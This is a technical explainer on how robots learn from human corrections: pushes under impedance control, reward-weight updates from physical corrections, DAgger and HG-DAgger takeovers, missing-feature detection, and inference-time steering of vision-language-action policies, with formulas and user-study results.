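# Steering robot policies through physical corrections and human takeovers

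## What it means to correct a robot by acting

A person can correct a robot by telling it what to do differently or by acting, such as by pushing its arm, taking the controls, or grabbing the wheel of a self-driving car. Correction here means any human input, during a run or just after it, that should change what the robot is doing. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses a household example. A robot arm carries a cup of coffee to a table but holds it so high that it would break if it slipped. Someone sitting beside the arm wants the cup lower.

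That person can push down on the arm while its controller keeps running, which is a physical correction. Or they can take over, move the arm to a better height and hand control back. Operators often take over by teleoperation, using a device that turns their movements into the robot's, such as a joystick, a headset or a second "leader" arm. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) uses a more elaborate rig, in which a virtual-reality system tracks the operator's wrists, two gloves record the fingers, and foot pedals start the intervention. The person can also make a verbal correction, such as saying "lower".

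In *PAKT* (2026), the operator can hold down a button to pause the policy and then guide the arm by hand. This is a takeover because the robot's own controller has stopped working on the task, even though it looks just like a push.

### Now, the rest of the run, and future runs

A correction can change the robot's current motion, the rest of the run after the person lets go, and future runs. People usually hope for all three because they don't want to keep making the same correction, but a robot can make any one of these changes without the others.

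The plainest example is a compliant arm under impedance control, which Losey and colleagues describe as the most common way of handling contact with people. The arm behaves as if a spring and a damper tied it to a planned path:

u = K(q_r − q) + B(q̇_r − q̇)

Here q is the position of the joints, q_r is their planned position at that moment, and the dotted symbols are the matching velocities. K is the stiffness of the spring, B is the strength of the damper, and u is the command to the motors. When a person pushes the cup down, q moves away from q_r, so the spring term grows and the person feels the arm resist. When the person lets go, the arm rises back toward q_r, which the push did not change. To keep the cup low, the person has to keep pushing all the way to the table. In the study by Losey and colleagues, ten people worked with such an arm and rated how well the robot had understood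 what they wanted. The average rating was 1.70 on a seven-point scale.

To change the rest of the run, a push has to change the robot's plan. One way is for the robot to treat the push as evidence about its objective, the reward function its behaviour should maximise, and replan using what it has learned.

Takeovers leave a similar gap. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, had a learned driver steer a car between obstacles while a person stood ready to take control by turning a wheel, and to return it by pressing a button. At the moment of return the car is in a better place, but the learned driver is the one that got into trouble. Its behaviour changes only when the researchers retrain it on the recorded recovery. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, draw the same line for robots in general: a new observation can change the next action while the model's parameters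 stay fixed, whereas training changes the parameters and with them later decisions. (They also allow for memory, which can carry a record forward without any training.)

If the arm runs a learned policy that takes camera images as input, pushing it down changes its next image and perhaps its next action. The arm might then stay low or rise again, depending on what the training data contained at that height. In either case, the policy has learned nothing about what the person wanted.

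Verbal corrections also need a separate round of training to carry over to later runs. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-level system in which a higher-level model issues short instructions and a lower-level one carries them out. A remark such as "move a bit to the left" temporarily replaces the higher-level model's instruction, so the arm responds at once. On long two-armed tasks, such as packing a bag, live remarks raised success from 15% to 50%. Fine-tuning the higher-level model on the recorded remarks preserved most of that gain in later runs, with a success rate of 45%.

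In *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used corrections mainly to improve future runs. The user stops the robot and types what it should have done. A language model then picks better actions for the moments just before the stop, and the policy retrains on those. The current attempt ends there unless the user also steps in physically, but verbal corrections alone raised average success in later attempts by 17.8%.

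A push can also affect future runs. In *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025), a person presses on a handle while the policy is still running, and both the small displacement and the measured force become training data. How long a correction lasts therefore depends much more on what the system does with it afterwards than on whether it was a push, a takeover or a sentence.

### What the robot is running

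A policy is the function, usually a neural network, that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. The simplest way to get one is behavioural cloning. A person teleoperates the robot through the task many times, software cuts the recordings into pairs of observation and action, and the network learns to output the person's action for each observation. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, write the training goal as

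maximise Σ log π(a_t | o_t)

where π is the policy, o_t an observation, a_t the person's action at that moment, and the sum runs over all the recorded pairs. Note what is absent. Nothing in the sum measures whether the cup arrives.

Many current robots run a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a large policy that takes images and a written command and outputs motion. *PhysVLA* (2026) describes a version that outputs seven numbers: three for how far to move the hand, three for how far to turn it, and one for the gripper.

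Most such policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of motor commands, and execute all or part of it before processing new camera images. Lazzati and colleagues report that nearly every large robot policy since ACT, one of the two systems that introduced the technique in its present form, uses action chunks. On Libero-90, a suite of 90 simulated tasks, chunked policies succeeded 89.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for policies that chose one action at a time. On a harder simulated task, hanging up a tool, the rates were 75.2% and 28.0%.

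Action chunking helps partly because people pause. A demonstrator opening a drawer stops for several steps at the handle before pulling. A single-step policy gets nearly the same image throughout the pause, so it can only learn to wait or move with some probability. A chunk can include the whole pause. Lazzati and colleagues also found that on Libero, a policy acting one step at a time on an older image did as well as chunking, so the benefit does not always come from committing to a sequence.

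Chunks can delay the robot's response to a correction. If a person pushes the cup down just after a chunk has begun, the remaining commands still come from an image taken before the push. *Catch Me If You Can* (2026) gives some idea of how much this delay affects performance. Its method adjusts each action inside a chunk to the latest observation, and average success on real-robot tasks rose from 51% to 73%. Those tests involved a changing scene, not human pushes, but a push in the middle of a chunk is subject to the same delay.

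### Why copied policies drift

Suppose every demonstration carried the cup ten centimetres above the table. The cloned policy makes a small error and the cup rises to fifteen. No demonstration shows a cup at that height, so the network has to extrapolate and may well raise the cup further. Researchers call this compounding error. A more skilful demonstrator doesn't reduce it, because they never visit the states in which the robot needs help.

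Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic account. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert's, measured in the states that the expert visits. Then the expected cost of a cloned policy exceeds the expert's by at most

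T²ε

The bound grows with the square of T because there are T steps at which the policy can first go wrong, each with probability ε, and a mistake can spoil up to T steps after it. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, out of a maximum cost of 100. On the expert's own states, the same policy would average 0.1 mistakes per run. The bound is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues point to problems in which the cost does grow with the square of T.

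Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It goes like this:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recording.
2. That policy runs, mistakes included. In the general version the expert still controls some of the steps, a share that shrinks from round to round.
3. For every state that came up, the expert supplies the action that he or she would have taken there.
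4. These new pairs join all the old ones, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and at the end the researchers keep whichever policy does best in validation.

The cup at fifteen centimetres is now in the data, with the right action attached. The bound becomes roughly

uTε

where u is the cost of recovering from one mistake: the most that a single wrong action can add to the total if the expert handles everything after it. With the same numbers, the bound is 0.1u. A slight tilt that the expert can right within a step or so might have u = 1, and the bound is then 0.1 instead of 10. But if the cup falls and smashes, no expert can recover, u approaches the full 100 steps, and the bound is back at 10. DAgger helps with mistakes that somebody could still fix.

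The comparison of 10 with 0.1u needs some care, because the guarantee rests on several conditions:

- The two values of ε are different quantities. For cloning, ε is an error rate on the expert's states. For DAgger, it is the average loss of the best available policy on the states that came up over all the rounds, and nothing ensures that this is also 0.001.
- The full bound adds a constant that does not grow with T. For short runs it could easily outweigh 0.1u.
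- The number of rounds must be on the order of uT. With u = 5 that means some 500 rounds, and the theorem assumes unlimited driving in each. With a fixed number of runs per round, the basic analysis asks for something on the order of u²T².
- The training loss must be bounded and strongly convex, roughly a bowl with one lowest point. Simple linear models can meet this condition. Deep networks in general do not.
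- The expert's share of control must shrink towards zero, and the expert must label every state that comes up.

DAgger worked better in practice than the theorem suggests. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart around a track floating in space, adding one lap of data per round. Cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds, and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned controller often got stuck against one. DAgger's later rounds included data from those moments, and its controllers learned to get free.

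More recent theory is mostly more pessimistic about robot arms. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), compounding error is fairly mild when actions come from a fixed list, and changing the training loss may be enough to remove the dependence on run length. In continuous control, where an action is a set of real numbers, the error can grow exponentially, and no change to the learning procedure alone avoids this. Lazzati and colleagues construct such a case, in which the loss grows at least as fast as 2^T ε. They also describe a case with slower growth, where each command is a target position that the arm more or less reaches. The rate for a single-step policy then returns to about T²ε, and a chunk of k actions divides it by k. With the numbers above, chunks of ten reduce the loss from 10 to 1, up to constants.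 Corrections add the missing states to the data, whereas chunks only slow the drift.

### Can acting stand in for telling?

DAgger requires a human expert to name the right action for a robot that the expert is not controlling. Kelly and colleagues argue that people do this badly because they rely on feeling the effect of their own control, which is a good reason to let them take the controls.

Taking the controls also has drawbacks. Liu and colleagues point out that physical intervention needs special equipment, skill or strength, and they cite a delay of one to two seconds between the start of a mistake and when an average user stops the robot. A policy that sends ten commands a second has sent ten to twenty by then. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) argues that language is poorly suited to fine adjustments of a moving arm and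 that full teleoperation discards the skill the policy already has.

The mathematics also assumes that the expert's action is, by definition, the right one. This is easy to miss because it held for the kart, and it is close enough to true when a competent person corrects a clumsy robot. The assumption becomes less safe as the robot improves, and a faster robot also leaves the person less time to act. It remains unclear whether correction by action can still replace verbal instruction when the robot is faster, more reliable and more capable than the person correcting it.

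## How a push changes the robot's objective

The compliant arm in the coffee example treats a push as a disturbance, like a knock against a chair. Its planned path was the best under some objective, and that objective doesn't change no matter how often the person presses down.

Losey and colleagues instead assume that people rarely push a robot arm for no reason. If someone pushes, the path is probably wrong. If that path was the best available under the robot's objective, the objective is probably wrong too, and the push is evidence about what it should have been.

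To use that evidence, the robot needs a set of possible objectives to choose from, and Losey and colleagues build these out of features. A feature is a number from 0 to 1 that measures one aspect of the task, such as how close the cup is to the table or how upright it is. The reward at any moment is

r = θ · φ − λ‖u_h‖²

Here φ is the list of features and θ is the list of their weights, so θ · φ is the weighted sum of the features. The last term penalizes the person's effort, where u_h is the torque that the push applies to the joints and λ is a positive constant. The designers choose the features in advance, but only the person knows the right weights.

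Formally, this is a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which part of the current state is hidden. The hidden part is θ, and each push is an observation of it. The most general version is a game in which the person and robot share one objective. Losey and colleagues connect pushes to weights by assuming that the probability of a push rises exponentially with the long-run reward it leads to under the person's own θ. Under this model, someone who wants the cup low will probably press down, may well press at a slant, and will occasionally press the wrong way. Researchers also apply the model to other kinds of feedback.

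### From a force to a new plan

Solving this problem exactly takes too long. Solvers available at the time could not find exact solutions within a second even on a toy problem whose state was four numbers. A seven-joint arm has fourteen for its joint positions and velocities alone, and the weights come on top. The method that ran on the real arm therefore takes a shorter route:

1. The arm follows its planned path, ξ_r, under impedance control, and the person pushes.
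2. Software spreads the force along the path to get a deformed path, ξ_h, which stands for what the person would have preferred.
3. It totals each feature along both paths, giving Φ(ξ_h) and Φ(ξ_r).
4. It moves the weights in the direction of the difference: θ_new = θ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)), where α is a learning rate.
5. A planner finds the path with the highest total reward under θ_new, and the arm follows that path from then on.

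The deformation in step 2 is

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

where U_h holds the push at the current moment and zeros at all others, and μ sets how far the path bends. The matrix A ties each point on the path to its neighbours. Without it, one point would jump to where the person pushed it while the rest stayed put. With it, the path bends smoothly and its two ends stay where they were.

Several approximations make the method fast enough. The largest is to plan as if the weights θ will become known at the next moment, which lets the software estimate them and choose the motion separately. As a result, the robot never moves just to find out what the person wants, and it never counts on being helped. The software also keeps a single best estimate of θ instead of a probability for every possible value, and it compares whole paths instead of working out the best action in every state.

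The last approximation gives the update its simple form. The exact probability of a preferred path involves an integral over every path the person might have preferred, and Losey and colleagues replace it with an estimate called Laplace's method. What remains is a trade-off, in which the new weights maximise

θ · (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − ‖θ − θ_old‖² / 2α

The first part is larger when θ rates the pushed path well above the planned one. The second part penalises large changes to the weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives exactly step 4. Here α is the variance of a bell curve around the old weights, so a large α describes a robot that was unsure of its objective to begin with.

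In step 5, the planner recomputes the whole path from start to goal, including the part the arm has already travelled. Planning from the arm's current position would be quicker, but the plan would then always pass through wherever the person was holding the arm, so the arm would never resist. People use that resistance to tell whether they still need to push.

### One weight or all of them

Pushing a seven-joint arm in exactly one respect is hard. A person who presses the cup down will often tilt it as well. Suppose that α is 0.5 and that the push has these effects:

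| Feature | Planned path | Pushed path | Change | Update all weights | Update one weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the table | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Uprightness of the cup | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0 |

The rule in step 4, which Losey and colleagues call all-at-once learning, changes both weights. The robot learns that the person wants the cup lower, and also, wrongly, that keeping it upright matters slightly less. Their alternative, one-at-a-time learning, assumes that a person means to change only one thing at any given moment. It updates the feature that changed most and ignores the rest. (The person can still correct a different feature a moment later.)

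Picking the largest change is a shortcut. Ideally, the software would calculate how changing each weight shifts the best path, then choose the weight whose shift best matches the push. That is too slow, so the method assumes that each weight mainly affects its own feature. The designers must also scale the features to be equally sensitive, because otherwise the largest change might only reflect the choice of units.

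The example also shows why the robot replans instead of adopting the pushed path. Suppose uprightness starts with a weight of 1 and closeness with a weight of 0, and a one-at-a-time update raises the closeness weight to 0.2. The old path then scores 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.9 = 0.96, while the pushed path scores only 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 = 0.94. But a path that is both low and level scores 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.04. If the arm can follow such a path, the planner will choose it, even though the person never demonstrated it.

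With the all-at-once weights of 0.95 and 0.2, the three scores are 0.915, 0.90 and 0.995, so the robot still chooses the same path. One slip does little harm, but ten pushes with the same slip would halve the weight on uprightness, and the person would then have to correct a weight that was right at the start.

### What the simulations and user studies found

Losey and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated point moving in a plane, where they could compare it with a slower, more complete solution. Normalised regret, the reward lost relative to the best possible behaviour, was 0.62 for the fast method and 0.55 for the slow one. The plain impedance controller did far worse than either. They also tested a robot that adopted each deformed path without learning from it. Its path improved only near the places where the simulated person had pushed, and the person had to keep pushing.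 After four corrections, the learning robot avoided a laptop on its own. Learning a reward also means that a correction near one table changes how the robot behaves near a second.

In another simulation, they compared the two update rules. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the rules gave identical behaviour. They then made the pushes noisy, so that the person tended to pull the cup towards their own body while trying to lower it. This person had to correct the all-at-once robot during 5.24 timesteps on average and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56, about a third fewer. One-at-a-time learning should handle exactly this kind of noise well, so the result is better evidence that the mechanism works than of how often real people need it.

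In the first user study, ten people worked with a seven-joint arm carrying a cup. In one task the arm tilted the cup, in another it carried the cup too high, and in a third it passed over a laptop. Each person worked with both the learning arm and the impedance arm. With the learning arm, people applied less force and spent less time pushing, and the resulting motion had a lower task cost, meaning it was closer to the desired motion. All three differences were significant (p < 0.0001). The average rating for how well the robot understood the person was 5.10 for the learning arm and 1.70 for the impedance arm.

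That jump is less impressive than it looks, because one of the survey items behind it was whether the robot had learned from the corrections, which an impedance arm cannot do. The study shows that learning from pushes beats ignoring them, but not whether another way of learning would have done as well.

People did not find the learning arm any more predictable than the impedance arm. One participant said that after a hard enough push the learning arm "would seem to fall into another mode". Replanning is a plausible cause. An impedance arm feels like a spring, so people who push it know what will happen when they let go, whereas pushing the learning arm changes some weights they cannot see, and the planner may respond by rearranging the whole motion.

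Each task in that study had only one wrong weight, so the two update rules were the same. The second study, with twelve people, gave the arm three features: path length, distance to the table and the angle of the cup. In one task only the weight on table distance was wrong, and in the other the weight on cup angle was also wrong.

When both weights were wrong, one-at-a-time learning ended with weights significantly closer to the right ones than all-at-once learning did. When only the table weight was wrong, it protected the cup angle, which was already right, but ended with a significantly worse table distance. In both tasks, one-at-a-time learning produced fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. However, they did not push for less time or with less force, and they did not feel more successful.

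In both studies, the researchers chose the right objective and showed participants the desired motion before they began. This was sensible, since nobody can measure how close a robot came to a preference that only the participant knows. But the studies therefore tested whether people can communicate a known objective by pushing. At home, a person may have only a vague sense that the cup looks wrong and may change their mind halfway to the table. Participants in the second study were also told which features the robot had and which update rule it used. Nearly all the participants in both studies had technical backgrounds.

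### Corrections that only make sense together

The update in step 4 treats every push as independent of the others. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where this fails. Two robot arms are carrying a full grocery bag towards one side of a table. A person wants them to go to the other side without squeezing or stretching the bag, but can push only one arm at a time. The first push has to distort the bag a little, and the second restores its shape. A robot that learns from the first push alone infers that the person doesn't care about the bag.

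The robot can avoid that mistake by waiting until the end and comparing the final path with the original, but then it learns too late to help with the current task. The final path may also be misleading, because the bag is in the right place along some stretches and in the right shape along others.

Li and colleagues score the sequence as a whole. For K corrections, each candidate θ gets

D(θ) = Σ d^(K−i) θ · Φ(ξ_i) − γ Σ ‖a_i‖²

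where ξ_i is the path after the i-th correction, a_i is the force of that correction, d discounts the earlier corrections and γ sets the penalty for effort. So the path after every push counts, and so does the work the person put in.

The software then compares D(θ) with D*(θ), the highest score that any sequence of K corrections could have reached under the same θ. The probability of the observed pushes is roughly exp(D(θ) − D*(θ)). If the person wants to protect the bag, even the best sequence distorts the bag slightly, because no one can push both arms at once. The distortion therefore counts much less against that hypothesis.

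Finding D* is slow because it requires choosing both when to push and how hard. The researchers sampled the push times at random, optimised the forces for each sample and stored the results before anyone touched the robots. During the task, the software only had to score the pushes people made.

Nine people corrected the two arms, five times each. The robot had to identify the right objective from three candidates. It did so in 82% of cases when it considered the sequence of pushes, in 53% when it used only the final path, and in 31% when it treated each push as independent. Guessing would give 33%, so the independent method was no better than chance on this task. This is a serious result for step 4, but the task was chosen to require linked pushes. In a simpler simulation with one robot, the final path alone did about as well as the sequence, because people could fix nearly everything before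 the end.

The drawback is that the robot can choose only from a short list of objectives, whereas the original update can move θ to any value. The researchers worked out D* in advance for each objective on the list, which is easy with only three. They told participants which objective to teach, as in the studies of Losey and colleagues.

### Corrections that no feature describes

The methods described so far work only if the robot already has a feature for what the person is correcting. Suppose the robot has a feature for distance to the table but none for the angle of the cup, and a person twists the cup upright. The twist will almost certainly move the cup slightly closer to the table or further away. The robot then learns from that change in distance, because its features capture nothing else about the twist.

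In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) saw this happen on a real arm. The weight on table distance took on meaningless values and the arm's motion oscillated. Keeping a probability distribution over θ does not solve the problem, because the distribution only gives how likely each candidate is compared with the others, and here all of them are wrong.

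Their answer is to measure how efficiently the person pushed. If the person wanted the change that the features recorded, there would have been an easiest way to produce it. The software computes that smallest push, u*, and compares it with the actual push, u:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is again the weight on effort. Suppose a push has a squared size of 10. If the smallest push with the same effect on the features has a squared size of 9, the difference is 1. If it has a squared size of 2, the difference is 8, and β is an eighth as large. Shoving a cup mostly sideways gives a low β because pressing straight down would bring it just as near to the table with less effort, and this suggests that the person wanted something else.

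The robot then scales its learning accordingly. In simplified form, the update becomes

θ_new = θ + α p (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

where p is the estimated probability that the known features explain the push. Twelve people supplied recorded pushes from which the researchers learned how β and p relate. With α at 0.5 and a change of 0.4 in closeness, a p of 0.1 changes the weight by 0.02 instead of 0.2.

Another twelve people corrected the arm in tasks where the relevant feature was either present or missing. The cautious robot had significantly lower regret than one that learned fully from every push when the feature was missing, and there was no significant difference when it was present. However, caution only stopped the robot from learning something false, so the cup still arrived at the wrong angle unless the person held it.

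Bobu and colleagues also describe cases in which the measure fails. In a separate test with full demonstrations, people moved the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for that distance. From one starting position, some of these motions also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot became confident that people meant to avoid the laptop. Telling the two explanations apart requires more data than a single correction provides. The problem gets worse as the list of features grows, because a longer list nearly always contains a feature that fits the motion. A low β may also mean that the features are fine but the assumed model of how people push is wrong.

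The planner was also too slow for the whole loop to run at the ideal rate of 60 times a second, and the robot ignored new pushes until it had finished processing the last one. People kept pushing until they felt the arm change course.

#### Teaching the missing feature

A robot that can detect a missing feature can also ask a person to demonstrate it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot requests "feature traces" when its confidence is low. For each trace, the person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is absent. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, the person moves the arm away from a point above the laptop several times, in different directions.

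A trace is useful because it carries an order. Every earlier point should have a higher feature value than every later one, so a trace of 39 points, about the average length in their data, gives 741 comparisons. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons, with the probability that state s ranks above state s′ set at

e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

This form tolerates some wobble in the person's hand. The training also pulls the starting points of all the traces towards the same value, and does the same for the end points. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then goes back to the push it couldn't explain and learns from it in the usual way.

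With an expert teacher, this produced more accurate rewards than a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations, even though the demonstrations contained more data points. Twelve other people then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor, because the pandemic ruled out using the real one. Their features were much closer to the expert's than to random ones. All twelve had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. It is still unknown whether people can teach a feature they have only noticed as an annoyance, and Bobu and colleagues doubt that anyone would know how to trace something as abstract as comfort.

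A longer follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also has people teach the features one by one before the robot learns how to combine them. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) learns from demonstrations, corrections, and preferences together. When the robot lacked one or more features, its method did better than both feature traces and the standard update, though that comparison used a simulated teacher.

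More recent work tries to get less ambiguous input from the person. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot uses a fixed sentence to state which feature it is unsure about, then asks for a demonstration. The experiment compares this with having people work out the problem by watching the robot. This reverses the coffee example, because the robot speaks and the person responds by moving the arm.

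*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) has the person move an object, such as a laptop under the arm, instead of pushing the robot. Because the robot's path stays the same, the correction can't include the accidental tilt that comes with a push, and the moved object is the only possible explanation for it. This works for complaints about objects, but it is hard to see how it would work for a cup that the robot carries at the wrong angle.

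### Policies that have no objective to update

A large end-to-end policy, such as a vision-language-action model trained by behavioural cloning, has no feature weights θ to change and no planner that would use them. Whatever makes it carry a cup high is spread across the network's parameters, along with everything else it has learned. The software can still deform a path when someone pushes the robot. *PPGuide* (2026) divides the alternatives to updating θ into retraining the policy and altering its output while it runs, without changing its parameters.

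The second option is closer to what a push did in the coffee example, because it takes effect at once. Many current policies generate an action chunk by starting from random numbers and refining them in several steps, a process called denoising. *VG-Steer* (2026) describes how software can steer such a policy by nudging every step:

v_new(a) = v(a) + w∇J(a)

Here a is the half-finished chunk, v is the direction in which the policy would refine it, and J scores how well the chunk suits some purpose. The gradient ∇J points towards chunks that score higher, and w sets how strongly the refinement is nudged that way. J can come from a model that predicts success or from a person. For a push, J might measure how close the chunk brings the hand to where the person moved it.

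J acts as a temporary objective that changes the next chunk but not the policy itself. Inference-Time Policy Steering, a method described in *Self-Guided Action Diffusion* (2025), accepts physical corrections, sketched paths and target points as inputs. It looks for actions that fit the person's intention while staying close to the motions in the training data. These aims can conflict. If w is too small, the policy behaves as before, and if it is too large, the arm does something that no demonstration covered.

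*RoboPrompt* (2026) handles the same trade-off differently, by turning a drawn line, a target point or a rough direction into a draft of the action, which the policy's own denoising then refines. The method requires no special training of the policy and worked on three different policies. Some policies generate actions one token at a time, like a language model, rather than by denoising. For these, *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* inserts tokens derived from the user's input into the sequence, and the policy completes the rest.

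Another approach adds a separate correction to the policy's action. In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, a person's presses on the handle train a small second policy, which also receives force readings. The second policy adjusts the original policy's output, while the original's parameters stay the same. On two tasks that require careful contact, flipping a book and fitting a belt, success rates rose by more than 50%. This method also did better than fine-tuning the original policy or retraining it from scratch. It is probably the nearest current equivalent of learning from a push, since the person presses against a working robot. *ORPA* (2026) also adds a correction, which depends on human feedback and adapts during the run.

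The accidental tilt has not gone away. A record of someone pressing the cup down contains the tilt too, and a network that learns to reproduce the whole correction will reproduce both. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) suggests one way round this. The person adds to the robot's motion with a handheld controller, and the action becomes

a = a_base + g B z

where g is 0 or 1 and switches the correction off or on. The moments at which people step in show when the base policy is becoming unreliable. The columns of B are directions of joint movement taken from people's corrections, and z says how far to go in each. The robot then learns for itself within those limits, so it doesn't have to copy any particular correction. If most people tilt the cup when they lower it, though, tilting may well end up among the permitted directions.

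One-at-a-time learning dealt with this more directly, because "upright" and "close to the table" were separate entries in a list. The list also made it clear what a push had taught the robot, and let the robot apply the lesson at the second table. An added correction carries over only as far as the network generalises, but it doesn't require anyone to write a list, which would be impossible for most household tasks.

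Run-time steering has a simpler limitation, in that its effect ends when the steering stops. *RoboPrompt* gets around this by saving the steered runs and using them as training data for DAgger. The person's line or target point then has a lasting effect, but only because it helped produce a good example for the policy to copy.

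## How takeovers train a policy

A takeover, like a steered run, affects later runs only if the policy trains on the recording. DAgger needs an expert to give the correct action for every state the robot reaches, and people do this badly.

### Why people make poor DAgger experts

Suppose a learned policy is driving a car, and the human driver's steering wheel is disconnected. When the car drifts towards the edge of the road, the driver turns the wheel, and the software records that angle as the correct action, but the car keeps drifting. Normally a driver turns a little, feels the car respond and adjusts. Without that response, the driver has to guess how far to turn.

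In another version of DAgger, the person supplies the labels after the run. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) tested this with ten people, who taught a robot to separate one object from a group on a table. Each person taught it both by steering it through the task and by watching it run its own policy, then labeling each state it had visited with the right command. With 60 runs of data, the policies trained on steering succeeded 60% of the time and those trained on labels 40%. The labels were often inconsistent, and the researchers concluded that people had trouble giving this kind of feedback.

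The gap probably has a second cause. An early policy makes mistakes that leave the gripper in awkward places, and recovering takes more complicated movements than the task itself. Those movements are hard to label and learn, and the robot won't need most of them once it can do the task.

Laskey and colleagues also ran simulations with a computed expert in place of a person. On a 15 by 15 grid, DAgger beat demonstrations when the policy was a simple linear model. The two did equally well when the policy was a deep decision tree, which can represent much more complicated behaviour. This held even when the software replaced labels with random ones 30% of the time, although both methods then needed more data. More data helps with random errors because they average out, but it won't remove a consistent error, such as a person always steering too hard.

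The general version of DAgger lets the expert drive some of the time. At each step, the car carries out the expert's action with probability β and the policy's action otherwise. Kelly and colleagues used this version as a comparison in their driving experiment. They started β at 0.85 and multiplied it by 0.85 after every round, so by the fifth round the expert's steering reached the car on only 44% of the steps.

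To the driver, this feels like lag because the wheel responds only some of the time. People often push a sluggish control further, and the car lurches when their input gets through. Kelly and colleagues compare this to pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's successive overcorrections make an aircraft swing more and more. They also point out that switching between two controllers can cause instability even when each is stable alone. The software records every overcorrection as an example of good driving.

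Keeping β high would give the driver more control, but at β = 1 the method is just behavioural cloning and drifts in the same way. Kelly and colleagues doubt that a good value in between always exists. In their simulations, DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had more control. They hypothesise that the lag had begun to spoil the labels.

### HG-DAgger step by step

Human-Gated DAgger (HG-DAgger) gives the person complete control during a takeover. "Human-gated" means that the person decides when the takeover begins and ends.

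The gate is a function of the current state x:

g(x) = 1 if x is outside P, and 0 otherwise

The permitted set P contains the states that the driver considers safe. This set exists only in the driver's judgement, and the software detects only that the driver has turned the wheel.

During round i, the combined system of person and policy behaves as follows:

π_i(x) = g(x) π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) π_N(o)

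Here π_H is the human and π_N is the current learned policy, which the paper calls the novice. Since g is always 0 or 1, only one of them controls the car at any time.

The person acts on the full state x, whereas the novice receives only an observation o. In this experiment o was seven numbers: the car's sideways position, direction and speed, the distances to both edges of its lane, and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane. If a driver swerved around a pothole, the training data would show a swerve with no apparent cause, because none of the seven numbers describes potholes.

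The data from round i are

D_i = {(o, π_H(x)) : g(x) = 1}

which means that the software keeps a step only if the person was driving at the time. The whole procedure is:

1. The person drives the task from start to finish, and a first novice trains on the recording by behavioural cloning.
2. The novice drives while the person watches.
3. When the car enters a state that looks unsafe, the person takes over, steers it back to a safe and steady position, and returns control.
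4. The software records each observation and action during that recovery. It also logs how uncertain the novice was at the moment of takeover.
5. After several runs, the new recordings join all the earlier ones, and a new novice trains on the whole collection.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

The person never shares control with the policy and never has to label an action that had no effect. The training data combines demonstrations of ordinary driving with recoveries from situations where it failed.

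### Learning how much doubt is too much

The log from step 4 gives HG-DAgger a second product, a threshold for judging when the finished policy is likely to fail.

The novice is an ensemble, a group of neural networks that all learn the same job. In states that resemble the training data, the networks tend to agree. In unfamiliar states nothing holds their outputs together, so they spread out. Kelly and colleagues measure this spread and call it doubt:

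d(o) = ‖diag(C)‖₂

C is the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs, and its diagonal holds the variances for steering and speed. If those are 0.03 and 0.04, doubt is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.

Using that number requires a threshold. An earlier method, EnsembleDAgger, let the novice drive only while its doubt was below a threshold, but gave no way to choose one. HG-DAgger sets the threshold, τ, from the driver's behaviour by averaging the novice's doubt at the most recent quarter of takeovers. If the log has 40 entries, τ is the mean of the last 10. Earlier takeovers are left out because they involved weaker novices, so we learn less from them about the finished policy.

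To test τ, the researchers started the finished policy in simulated states on either side of the threshold:

| Starting state | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average time off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt at or below τ | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.6 s |
| Doubt above τ | 7.53 | 12.09 | 3.7 s |

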